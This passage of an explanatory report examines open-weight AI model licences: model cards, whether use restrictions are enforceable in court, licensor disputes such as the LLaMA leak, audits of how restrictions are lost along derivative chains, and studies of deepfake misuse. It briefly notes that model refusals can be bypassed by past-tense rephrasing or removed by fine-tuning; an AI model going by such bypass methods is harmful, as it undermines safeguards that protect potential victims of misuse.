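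A polite request persuaded one uploader to write a model card when the hub's template had not, so social pressure can work, though this depended on the uploader being willing to answer. The scale also counts every remaining refusal as a defect. The people pressing hardest for honest measurement of uncensored models mostly want to know whether the models are uncensored enough. A cautious builder could still use their figures by reading the scale in reverse.

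In July 2026, members argued over a joke model that wasn't labeled as a joke, and Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, offered them a way to publish test scores. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, anyone can propose a score for any model by submitting a small file, and the score appears on the model's page with a "community" badge while the proposal is open. To get a "verified" badge, the person must run the test on Hugging Face's computing service with approved software.

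Community scores could reveal that a model performs far worse than its author claims on its page, even if the author never admits it. But authors keep considerable control, because Hugging Face lets them remove a disputed score by closing the proposal. Hugging Face also has to approve each benchmark, and the examples it gives test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Unless someone registers a test of refusals and Hugging Face accepts it, users won't learn from these scores whether a model will help with a scam. Hugging Face still describes the feature as a work in progress.

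### Whether fuller cards change behaviour

Liang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of model cards. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a comparison group.

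The results for the two batches differed. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0%, with an error range of 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost exactly as much as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, since the second batch's three weeks also included Thanksgiving and the comparison group should have accounted for any seasonal dip. With so few models, chance is at least as good an explanation.

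Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that fuller cards help people choose suitable models, because a fuller card might only make the page look more professional. For an uncensored model, more downloads could also mean more misuse. The experiment did not measure whether anyone chose a different model, added a filter or avoided a use that the card warned against.

Nobody appears to have tested those effects. Chae and colleagues leave the question of whether better documentation and rules reduce misuse to future research, and warn that cause and effect would be hard to establish. They suggest tracking misuse across models with better and worse documentation, and running controlled experiments on developers. For example, researchers could give two groups of application builders the same altered model, tell only one group its refusal rate, and count how many in each group add safeguards.

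Asking for fuller disclosure could also lead makers to write less if they notice that what they write can be used against them. On GitHub, a project's documentation can count against it, and the label on the GLM-5.3 copy that Hugging Face removed may have counted against that copy too. Hubs that want candid model cards would need to judge models partly by how they behave in tests, so that deleting an honest sentence no longer helps an uploader keep a model online.

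## Whether use restrictions can be enforced in law

A model card can only warn against a harmful use, so developers who want to forbid it put a restriction in the licence and hope that a court would enforce the restriction.

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented text model, bans harassment in its licence. A stranger then uses a redistributor's compressed copy of Heron-Classroom, the security teacher's version, to send abuse to a former colleague. To sue the stranger, the company would need a copyright the stranger had infringed or a contract the stranger had broken. It would also have to show that it had lost something or that an order to stop would do some good.

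*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the fullest sceptical account. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that a developer would have difficulty at each of these stages. They write about American law but cite scholars who have similar doubts about copyright in Canada and the European Union.

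### Is there copyright in weights?

Copyright would help the company most because it binds people who never agreed to the company's terms. The stranger would need permission to copy Heron, and the company could attach conditions to that permission.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights have a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would register AI-generated material only where a person had creative control over it. It compared a prompt to instructions to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the model. They also argue that the numbers are functional, since a computer uses them to turn an input into an output, and American copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation.

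The best argument that copyright protects weights is that compiled software also consists of numbers people cannot read, and an American court held in 1983 that copying it infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of any human text. The distinction is sensible, but a judge might not accept it. Most cases that denied protection to functional software involved someone who copied part of a program, such as its interface, while anyone who downloads a model copies the whole file. Chae and colleagues (2026) also think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, but say there is no settled precedent.

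A developer could instead claim copyright in the selection of its training data. The selection must involve some creativity, and Henderson and Lemley do not think taking whatever is available on the internet is creative enough. The developer probably owns the software it supplies for running the model, but users can switch to another program.

A developer could also write some original text, train the model to memorise it, and claim that every copy of the weights contains a copy of the text. Henderson and Lemley expect developers to avoid this argument because authors and publishers are using it against them. OpenAI has already lost one case over it. eWEEK's *German Court Ruling Could Change AI's Tune* reports that German judges treated a language model's memorisation of song lyrics as copyright infringement.

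If weights have no copyright, permissive licences lose force as well. Nobody would need the developer's permission to copy the weights, so nobody would have to keep an MIT notice with them. The Free Software Foundation would prefer copyleft to responsible AI licences, but copyleft has the same weakness.

### What the open-source cases support

Supporters of use restrictions can point out that courts have enforced the terms of free licences. In the leading American case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Robert Jacobsen had released software for controlling model trains under a licence that required anyone who passed it on to credit the authors and describe any changes they had made. A company copied some of the files without doing so. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that these terms were conditions of the copyright licence, so someone who ignored them could be liable for copyright infringement as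 well as breach of contract. The trial judge still refused an injunction because there was not enough evidence of harm, and the parties later settled.

A second case, *MDY v. Blizzard*, is less encouraging. It concerned a program that played World of Warcraft for its user, which the game's terms prohibited. In 2010 another appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to a right reserved to the copyright owner, such as copying or distribution. The ban on automated play had no such connection. The court worried that companies could otherwise turn any conduct they disliked into infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it.

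An OpenRAIL licence contains both kinds of term. The flow-down clause and the duty to keep notices concern distribution, so they resemble Jacobsen's terms. The ban on harassment concerns what someone does with the model afterwards, so it looks more like the ban on automated play. So even if copyright covers Heron's weights, the company would probably have a stronger case against a redistributor who dropped the restrictions than against the stranger who broke them. BigScience made the whole licence subject to the list of forbidden uses, which gives the company an argument, but *MDY* suggests that wording alone may not be enough.

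### A contract after three transfers

Without copyright, the company would have to rely on a contract. Henderson and Lemley say that American courts make it easy to form one online. A conspicuous link to the terms is often enough, and the official pages for Meta's Llama and Stability AI's models also made people click to accept. If Heron's page worked the same way, the teacher has a contract with the company.

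The redistributor and the stranger may not be bound by the licence, because contracts bind only the people who make them. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and they found one outside website that offered Stable Diffusion without showing any terms. If the teacher posted Heron-Classroom without the restrictions, the company could sue the teacher for failing to pass them on, but the teacher has not harassed anyone and may have little money.

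The flow-down clause is meant to solve this by creating a new agreement at each transfer. The teacher accepts the company's terms, the redistributor accepts the teacher's, and the stranger accepts the redistributor's. A single upload without the terms breaks this chain of agreements. Courts have occasionally let the terms on an object or a piece of software bind its later owners, but Henderson and Lemley doubt they would do so for weights, because there may be no property for the terms to attach to.

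Even a valid contract can be unenforceable in the United States. Contracts come under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. This rule, called preemption, stops people from using a contract to regain control over material that copyright law deliberately leaves free.

Appeals courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court held that an ordinary contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, a view that would protect most licences from preemption. Another court disagreed in 2022, after the lyrics website Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the songs, so it based its claim on its terms of service, and lost. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, rejected similar claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that collected and sold public posts.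 Alsup wrote that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" for material it did not own.

Henderson and Lemley expect these arguments to affect some licence terms more than others:

| Term | Why it might fail | Why it might survive |
|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models | It controls copying and restricts competition | Some courts uphold almost any contract |
| Non-commercial use only | It excludes businesses whatever they offer to pay | It resembles a promise to pay, which courts usually enforce |
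| No harassment, deception or malware | It may still give a company private control over something it does not own | It protects privacy or public safety and has less to do with copying |

Restrictions on harmful use have the best chance of being enforced. Henderson and Lemley are "of two minds", since they dislike letting companies create legal duties by posting terms on a website but would be sorry to lose the restrictions that prevent harm. They think the policy reasons for enforcing these restrictions may sway judges. Judge Alsup left some room for this when he wrote that copyright does not displace state privacy laws.

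A developer might also avoid suing to enforce its terms because a win could help others sue it. AI companies have trained models on text and video from websites whose terms may forbid it, and a ruling that such terms are binding could strengthen the websites' claims. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this concern is one reason companies have not tested their own terms in court.

### Could a developer sue someone for removing refusals?

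A licence that lets people modify a model normally lets them retrain it to answer more questions. The teacher who made Heron more willing to discuss hacking complies with OpenRAIL-M as long as the modified model's licence keeps the list of forbidden uses.

A developer might also try to use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works. It could argue that its model has memorised copyrighted text, that the model's refusals act as a lock on this text, and that anyone who removes the refusals has broken the lock.

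Henderson and Lemley think this would fail. Refusals are too easy to bypass to count as a lock. People can sometimes get around them by rephrasing a question in the past tense, and customising a model for an innocent purpose can accidentally weaken them. With open weights there is also nothing to unlock, because the developer has already given everyone the file. American law therefore gives developers even less control over a model's behaviour than over its permitted uses.

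### A use policy beside an Apache licence

Some developers publish weights under Apache 2.0 and put their restrictions in a separate policy. Chae and colleagues argue that this makes the policy harder to enforce, because the licence already permits uses that the policy prohibits.

Suppose Heron's company had chosen Apache 2.0 and posted a policy against malware on its website. The licence lets anyone use, change and distribute the model. Its few conditions apply to distributing the model and don't restrict how people use it. If the company sued someone for using the model to write malware, the defendant could argue that the company had already permitted it through the licence.

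The company might answer that the user made two agreements, one to receive the licence and another to follow the policy. But Apache 2.0 does not require users to click or sign anything, so the company would need separate evidence that the user accepted the policy or at least had fair notice of it. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are sceptical of terms that a website links to without drawing attention to them. Alibaba would find this especially difficult with its Qwen policy, because the models' cards and licences do not mention the policy.

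A click-through page that showed both documents would help with notice, but a judge would still have to decide which one prevailed. The page also would not reach people who got the model from someone else, who might never see the policy.

Apache 2.0 lets people who modify a work put their own terms on the modified version. The teacher could therefore release Heron-Classroom under a licence that bans malware, which would be a clearer rule than the one set by the company that made Heron. The company could also have avoided the contradiction by putting its restrictions in the licence and no longer calling it Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues recommend a similar approach, a licence designed for open weights that includes the use policy. That would remove the contradiction, but not the doubts about copyright or about people who never agreed to the terms.

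### What a court could order, and for whom

The usual remedy for a broken contract is money to make up for a loss. Heron's company gave the model away, so it has not lost a sale when someone uses the model to send abuse. It might say that the abuse harmed its reputation, but it would have to prove how much. Henderson and Lemley similarly expect damages to be "hard to ascertain" when companies sue over a model's output, and the difficulty is at least as great when the weights are free.

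Contractor and colleagues suggest that licensors add requirements, such as annual audits or regular usage reports, where violations are hard to detect. This could work for a hospital that signs an agreement with a developer, but it would not work for a model with a million anonymous downloads.

An injunction may be more useful than damages. A court could order the stranger to stop using Heron and delete it, or order the redistributor to take down its page, and could punish either for disobeying. But the order would apply only to those people and anyone working with them. Other users would keep their copies, and the court could not give orders to people nobody had identified.

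The harassed colleague has suffered most but is not a party to the licence. Outsiders can normally enforce a contract only if the people who made it intended to give them that right, and a general ban on harassment does not clearly show that intent. The colleague would probably have a better chance under ordinary harassment law. The RAIL Initiative's advice to sue only in exceptional cases is reasonable for a volunteer project, but it leaves the victim dependent on whether the developer chooses to sue.

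Public authorities can sometimes act against misuse without relying on a model's licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used adapted open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The case relied on California's law against unlawful business practices, and Henderson and Lemley note that the city, not the models' developers, brought it.

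California has also tried to strengthen licences by statute. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content and to make their licensees keep the labelling feature. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the statute itself imposes the duty to stop, it matters less whether the developer owns a copyright. Few use restrictions have this statutory support, and enforcement still depends on someone noticing the breach.

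### What licensors have done

Meta made the best-known attempt to recover a model. In February 2023 it released the first LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone leaked the weights online. Meta then sent takedown notices to sites hosting the model, including one to GitHub in March. The DMCA provides these notices for copyright owners, so Meta was in effect claiming copyright in LLaMA. It was trying to limit who could have the weights, not what people did with them. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. In July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download under its licence.

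Stability AI also failed to control a release. In October 2022 Runway, whose staff had helped create Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI had paid for the computing and had not yet released that version. It asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied on the model's page that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI withdrew the request. It had been delaying the release partly because it worried about misuse, but its takedown request was about ownership.

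The dispute over Stable Diffusion 3 was mainly about money and control of later models. Civitai temporarily banned the model in June 2024, along with other models trained on images it generated, because it thought the licence was unclear and might give Stability AI too much power over what users built. In July, Stability AI issued a new licence that let small businesses use the model for free, and Civitai allowed it back. Stability AI had not sued anyone, but Civitai took the licence seriously enough to turn away a popular developer's newest model, and this gave it the leverage to get better terms for its users. The new licence still forbids using the model or its images to build a competing foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt).

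Disputes over credit are common too. From version 3.1, Meta's licence required developers who built on Llama to put "Llama" at the start of their model's name. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing one of its Pangu models on Alibaba's Qwen without saying so, which Huawei denied. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two more cases from March 2026. Cursor, a programming software company, released a feature built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, and the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model based on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original MIT licence file.

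Missing credit is easier to detect than misuse, because outsiders can compare published files and test how similar two models are. A credit requirement is also closer to the kind of term the court enforced for Jacobsen. The claim against Rakuten may be stronger than it looks, even if weights have no copyright, because the deleted licence would also have covered any code that DeepSeek wrote. But a company can fix such a breach by restoring a file or adding a line of text, and this does not show whether a court would enforce a ban on harassment.

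In the clearest dispute over a harmful use, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's use policy forbade military uses, and the dispute ended with a statement from the company that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke the policy. Meta had no practical way to take the model back, and to enforce the policy it would have had to sue researchers in China who might never have accepted its terms. Meta could lift the ban for anyone it chose, and within days it announced that it would let American national security agencies and defence contractors use Llama.

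Henderson and Lemley consider sexual images of people who did not consent to them a perfect test case for enforcement, since almost all licences for open image models forbid making them and many people have clearly done so. Yet as of December 2024, they knew of no model developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term. Cost alone does not explain this, because some of the developers are among the world's largest companies and lawyers might take such cases for free.

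Developers do enforce similar rules on models they host. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the account of a developer who had used its technology to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president.

No court in any country appears to have published a judgment that enforces or strikes down a behavioural restriction in a model licence. McDuff and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that such clauses had not been "tested in court", and that still seems to be true. A ruling may have gone unnoticed, and some disputes may have ended in settlements or private arbitration, which parties often keep confidential.

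### Whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Contractor and colleagues had an answer to much of this before Henderson and Lemley wrote. They argued that companies check the licence of any software they plan to use and will obey its restrictions to avoid an expensive lawsuit. The risk of a lawsuit can deter a company even if the developer would lose, as long as a cautious lawyer thinks that the developer might win or that finding out would cost too much.

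The licence for JSON, a common data format, states that "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues cite this clause as hard to enforce, since most people can persuade themselves that they are not evil. But the clause also supports their position in a way they did not intend. Its author, Douglas Crockford, has recounted that lawyers at IBM asked for an exemption. If a large company's legal department worried about that sentence, it would probably worry about BigScience's thirteen detailed restrictions too.

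Civitai's ban on Stable Diffusion 3 and the trouble corporate lawyers had with BigCode's draft also fit the argument. These cases show that untested terms can change what organisations do, but usually by making them avoid the model or ask for different terms. They do not show that anyone used a model more responsibly. Companies with legal departments also have reputations to protect and other laws to obey, so many would have avoided harassment and malware anyway. An individual who uses a model to send abuse has no lawyer to consult and little reason to expect a lawsuit.

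Some supporters of the licences admit the weakness. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (2024), a position paper by McDuff and colleagues, lists as a risk that licences could "simply be ineffective". But an earlier version of the paper also describes a limit on where software is used, which a licence can set more easily than a general law. For example, a translation program that makes many mistakes may be harmless on holiday but dangerous in a hospital.

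Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid, because a statute binds people whether or not they have accepted a licence and does not depend on who owns the weights. They also advise developers to rely more on technical safeguards. This advice suits companies that host their models better than those that publish the weights, because users can remove most safeguards from an open model. A developer can publish restrictions now for the companies that will read them and still support a law to cover everyone else.

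The uncertainty created by untested clauses may also be affecting which licences developers choose. McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion moved from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source one and back, and that DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, without the use restrictions it had placed on V3. They think developers care about how people use their models but struggle with this uncertainty.

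## Whether people comply with use restrictions

No court has settled whether a use restriction binds anyone, so these licences mostly depend on people following them voluntarily. People who share a model have to pass on its terms, and people who run it have to avoid the forbidden uses.

People can stay within a licence's use restrictions even when a redistributor fails to pass them on, and can break them after reading them. Suppose the redistributor of Heron-Classroom, a retrained version of the invented text model Heron, forgets to copy the licence, and only students doing homework download the compressed copy. The redistributor has broken the flow-down clause, but nobody has used the model for harassment or malware. Someone else downloads the original Heron, reads the licence and sends abuse with the model anyway.

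Several teams have compared public pages to see whether people pass on licence terms. Researchers know much less about what people do with the models. Both questions now matter more because, as Longpre and colleagues found, licences with acceptable use policies account for a growing share of downloads, mainly replacing licences that allow any use.

### From one model to the next

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million Hugging Face models and compares licence tags across 320,065 pairs of a parent model and its derivative. The tags differed in 15% of pairs, and most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the agreement. When people changed the tag on a Gemma derivative, they most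 often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts those uses or requires a copy of the Gemma agreement.

The 15% is a share of all pairs, many of which had no restrictions to lose because permissive licences dominate the hub. A derivative that stayed under Apache 2.0, for example, counted as unchanged. The rate among restricted models alone would be more useful because it would measure how often restrictions disappear.

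A changed license tag does not always indicate a breach. The new terms of an OpenRAIL derivative may still list the forbidden uses, which the tag alone cannot show. A derivative tagged "openrail" instead of "creativeml-openrail-m" would count as a change even if the restrictions were almost identical. Some uploaders also choose the wrong tag by mistake. The method can miss breaches too, since someone can keep the Gemma tag without ever supplying the agreement.

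However, the changes mostly ran in one direction, whereas random mistakes would run in both. Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences from those people tended to leave to those they tended to adopt, and 84% of the changes followed that order. They suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Familiarity may explain as much of the pattern, because most programmers already know Apache 2.0 and MIT and few have read Gemma's terms.

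Derivative models also tend to have less documentation. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A derivative's card may therefore omit the original developer's warnings even when it keeps the licence tag.

In June 2026 Ajibode and colleagues looked for a more specific failure, in which a derivative of a RAIL-licensed model carries some other kind of licence. They traced families of language models, recorded the sequence of licences along each line of descent, and flagged sequences in which one licence seemed incompatible with the next. They found conflicts in 87 of 250 distinct sequences using only the licences that uploaders had declared, and in 154 of 419 after software filled in the missing licences. A RAIL licence followed by a non-RAIL one made up 5.3%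 of the conflicts, and a Llama or Gemma licence followed by an ordinary one made up 19.3%.

The study is good evidence that people replace RAIL licences, but not of how often they do it. It counted each distinct sequence once, whether it occurred in one family or a thousand, so the 5.3% is not the share of RAIL models that lose their restrictions. The percentages imply only about nine RAIL conflicts out of 171. The researchers also could not tell from the tags whether a derivative's new licence repeated the old restrictions. The software that filled in missing licences was right for about 74% of test models, so some conflicts may not exist. The researchers probably missed other conflicts, because they kept only the most downloaded parent of a merged model and ignored any restrictions on the others.

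### From a model to an application

Use restrictions disappear far more often when developers build a model into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, gathered records of 1.6 million models and linked the popular ones to nearly 140,000 GitHub projects. They searched Python code for the names of about 9,000 models and checked that each program ran the model instead of just mentioning it in a comment. They then identified each project's licences with a scanner and applied rules about which licences could follow which. Of 362,424 steps from a model to an application, 35.5% broke the rules, nearly always because the project had a permissive licence and the model did not.

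That figure makes compliance with use restrictions look better than it is in one way, because it includes all the steps that began with a permissively licensed model and so had no restrictions to lose. Where the model had an AI-specific licence, the kind that usually restricts use, only 0.4% of steps led to a project that also had an AI-specific licence.

The figure may also greatly overstate conflicts, because Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence. The conflict rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2% when they used a table based on the European Commission's licensing tool, and to 1.1% with a table from an earlier study. They reply that these tables were designed for ordinary software and leave out AI restrictions. This is a fair criticism, but 85% of their conflicts involved an AI-specific licence followed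 by a permissive one. Without those cases, their rate would be about 5%.

A developer could reasonably dispute the rule. Many programs fetch the model from Hugging Face with a line of code instead of including the weights, and the project's MIT licence covers the code the developer wrote. OpenRAIL-M's flow-down duties apply to people who distribute the model or a derivative of it, and a program that tells a computer where to find the weights does not clearly distribute either. Chae and colleagues point out that what counts as a derivative work is much less settled for models than for software. The case for a breach is stronger if the project includes the weights or offers the model as an online service.

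The scanner could also give false alarms. It looked at licence and notice files, so it could miss restrictions that a developer had put in a website's terms of use. It might also fail to recognise restrictions that a company had reworded to fit its own contracts, as BigCode allows.

The missing terms may matter even where nobody has broken a licence, because people who use the application may never learn that the model's developer forbids medical advice.

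*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a narrower audit by the same group at Queen's University in Canada, followed 232,270 routes from a training dataset through a model to an application. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the application kept it 4.2% of the time and had a permissive licence instead 78% of the time. Permissive licences stayed in place along the whole route 95% of the time. BigCode had tried to make its terms easy to pass on, but of the 321 applications that used its StarCoder model and had a recognised licence, 314 dropped the StarCoder licence.

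The rise from 0.4% to 4.2% does not mean that compliance improved. The later audit covered only models whose makers had declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and these makers may be unusually careful or careless. It also compared licence labels rather than the full text, so the objection about programs that merely fetch a model still applies.

### Missing notices

Developers also fail to comply with permissive licences, which suggests that much of the loss of use restrictions comes from neglect rather than objection. The MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice, which should be easy.

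*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) reports that the licence text and notice are rarely both there for users to keep. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, 3.2% included both, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. Of 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both. Only three of those organisations, Intel, Microsoft and the research institute Ai2, included a full licence text with any of their datasets or models.

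The researchers downloaded files with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE and README, and used a scanner that recognised a licence if at least 90% of its text was present. This method could miss a licence in an unusual place, so they checked it against full scans of 1,089 repositories. It had missed every licence in 6.4% of them, but in only 2.2% of the model repositories, which is far too few to explain the result.

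The researchers' description of these organisations as "noncompliant" is more questionable. A company that owns a model does not break its own licence by leaving the text off the model's page, but it does make the licence harder for others to follow, because they cannot preserve a notice that was never there. Someone else would breach the licence by passing on a model without the notice it came with. To test for this, the researchers took the few models with complete paperwork and looked for their copyright notices in linked applications. They found the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). They searched for the same words in the same order, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so a reworded credit would have counted as missing.

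The gap between GitHub and Hugging Face probably has more to do with the sites' design than with their users' respect for the law. GitHub projects usually keep the licence in a separate file. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a licence in a field on the model card without adding the licence itself, and 97% of the datasets and models with licence information have it in the card's text file. Hugging Face could reduce accidental loss of licence terms by automatically copying a parent model's full licence into each derivative's files, though uploaders could still delete it deliberately.

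### How small losses add up

Even if most people pass on the terms, many users at the end of a long chain may never receive them. The following figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 copies of Heron each pass through three handoffs, from the developer to a fine-tuner, then to a redistributor, then to an application builder, and 80% of the people passing on the model at each handoff keep the terms:

| After | Copies that still have the terms |
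|---|---|
| First handoff | 800 |
| Second handoff | 640 |
| Third handoff | 512 |

If four in five people passed on the licence's use restrictions at each of three stages, about half of 1,000 copies would lose them. If 95% did so, 857 copies would still have them. This calculation assumes that people choose independently and that nobody restores missing terms, although a careful builder could look up the original licence.

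Real chains are usually shorter, and the terms are lost less evenly across the steps. Longpre and colleagues found that models changed two or more times accounted for 7% of downloads, and Ajibode and colleagues found that most family lines involved only one kind of change. The measured losses are concentrated at the last step, when people build applications. If 90% of people kept the terms at each of the first two handoffs (again an invented figure) and 4.2% kept them at the third, as in the July 2026 audit, about 3% of applications would have them. Efforts to improve compliance should therefore start with application builders.

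### What people do with the models

Most of the evidence about forbidden uses concerns sexual images of real people. People who make tools for making these images often publish them under a recognisable name, so researchers can find and count them. Someone who uses a text model to harass a colleague has no reason to publish a tool, so this kind of misuse is harder to find and count.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which users downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four-fifths were LoRA adapters. According to guides, a person could make one from about 20 photographs, and one video promised to show how in 15 minutes. Not all the subjects were famous. More than 1,000 models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

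The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They identified 2,083 that depicted real people, and 96% of these depicted women. They found no sign that any of the women had consented. By December 2024, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai were models of real people.

These figures measure how easily people could make deepfakes, and give only a rough indication of how many people broke a licence. Stable Diffusion's original licence forbade deepfakes made to harass someone, but not all deepfakes. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work, meaning sexual content). These counts probably understate how many models were intended for sexual images, because Civitai prohibited such images of real people at the time, which gave makers a reason to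 avoid the more explicit tags. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run the models to see what they produced.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, tried to find out which open video models people used for sexual content. They searched for the names of ten popular model families in three general and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. For each family, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means the family appeared disproportionately in sexual results.

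They also recorded whether each licence mentioned intimate images made without consent. Putting the two sets of results together gives a rough test of whether a ban makes a difference:

| Model family | Ban in the licence | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio on Civitai and the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | Not mentioned | 2.54 | 1.50 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Yes | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| HunyuanVideo | Yes | 0.70 | 0.67 |
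| Stable Virtual Camera | Yes | 0.46 | No data |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | Yes | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| CogVideoX | Not mentioned | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Mochi 1 | Not mentioned | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| LTX-Video | Not mentioned | 0.04 | 2.33 |
| Cosmos | Yes | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| SeedVR2 | Not mentioned | 0.00 | 0.82 |

A ban has no visible effect here. Of the two models with the highest ratios on Reddit, one has no ban and the other has two sections devoted to one. But the test is too weak to rule out an effect. It covers only ten models, and people may have preferred Wan because it made better videos. The measure is also noisy, since LTX-Video was almost absent from Reddit's sexual forums but prominent in Civitai's sexual results.

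More importantly, many of the sexual videos may show invented adults, which a ban on images made without consent does not cover. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for sexual content in general indicates its use for abuse. That is plausible, but they did not count any confirmed breaches.

Their comparison of three generations of Stable Diffusion is more informative about what changes behaviour. Stability AI trained the first generation on internet images with little filtering, and removed adult images from the data for the second. Users complained, and Stability AI appears to have relaxed the filter for the next model, SDXL. On Civitai, 37,075 models with sexual tags were based on the first generation, 186 on the second and 19,015 on SDXL.

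The second generation was unpopular overall, which accounts for some of the drop. But only 20 sexual models were based on it for every 100 others, compared with 49 for the first generation and 69 for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues caution that changes in the models' design may also have contributed. Even so, missing training data was evidently harder for users to get around than licence restrictions usually are.

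### Why nobody knows the overall rate

To calculate a compliance rate for an open-weight model, someone would have to count all its uses and the forbidden ones, and nobody has either count. A person who runs a model at home sends no prompts to its developer. The hub records the download, but not whether or how much the person used the model. Hawkins and colleagues say that, for this reason, statistics on how many intimate deepfakes people make are unlikely to become available.

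Suppose Heron has a million downloads and its developer receives ten convincing complaints of harassment in a year. Heron could have ten abusive users, or it could have 100,000 if nearly all of their victims never found out which model wrote the messages.

Compliance leaves no public trace either. A company that drops its plan for a symptom checker after reading a ban on medical advice has no reason to announce it. Researchers tend to look where misuse is easiest to find, such as sexual forums or applications built on uncensored models. 10a Labs classed a quarter of those applications as malicious. Results from these places can make misuse look more common than it is among all users, but they also leave out everything people do privately.

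Reports from victims and the public show harm that others have noticed. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These reports cover generated images and other material, such as grooming guides. The rise is alarming, but the figures do not show which models people used, whether a licence forbade the use, or how much of the rise came from better detection.

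Hosted models are easier to study because everyone uses the same service. When people misused the image editor in xAI's Grok in late December 2025, researchers estimated that it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Nobody could make such an estimate for all the private copies of Stable Diffusion. The episode also shows that a company can control a model and still fail to prevent abuse.

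### Tools for tracking adherence

McDuff and colleagues, who support use restrictions, call the existing tools for tracking adherence to them "severely lacking". They distinguish between tracking which licences developers adopt and tracking whether users obey them.

Adoption of use restrictions is easier to measure than compliance with them. Hugging Face publishes licence tags that software can collect. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that helped people write licences from a standard list of clauses, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. Each licence had its own identifier, so anyone could check which restrictions applied. Standard wording also makes licences easier to search for.

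Software can also help people pass on the terms. The 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues included a prototype that compares the licences of a project and its models and recommends compatible ones. It found at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Many developers could therefore resolve the conflict without replacing the model, provided they ran the program and accepted its legal assumptions.

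To learn what people do with a model, McDuff and colleagues start with three methods from open-source software: automated code scans, manual review, and community reports. A scan can find Heron inside a public program, but the code for a chatbot that teaches security may look much like the code for one that writes malware. A human reviewer might tell them apart by reading their instructions and documentation, but only if the projects are public. A university team that releases one model is also unlikely to have staff for this work.

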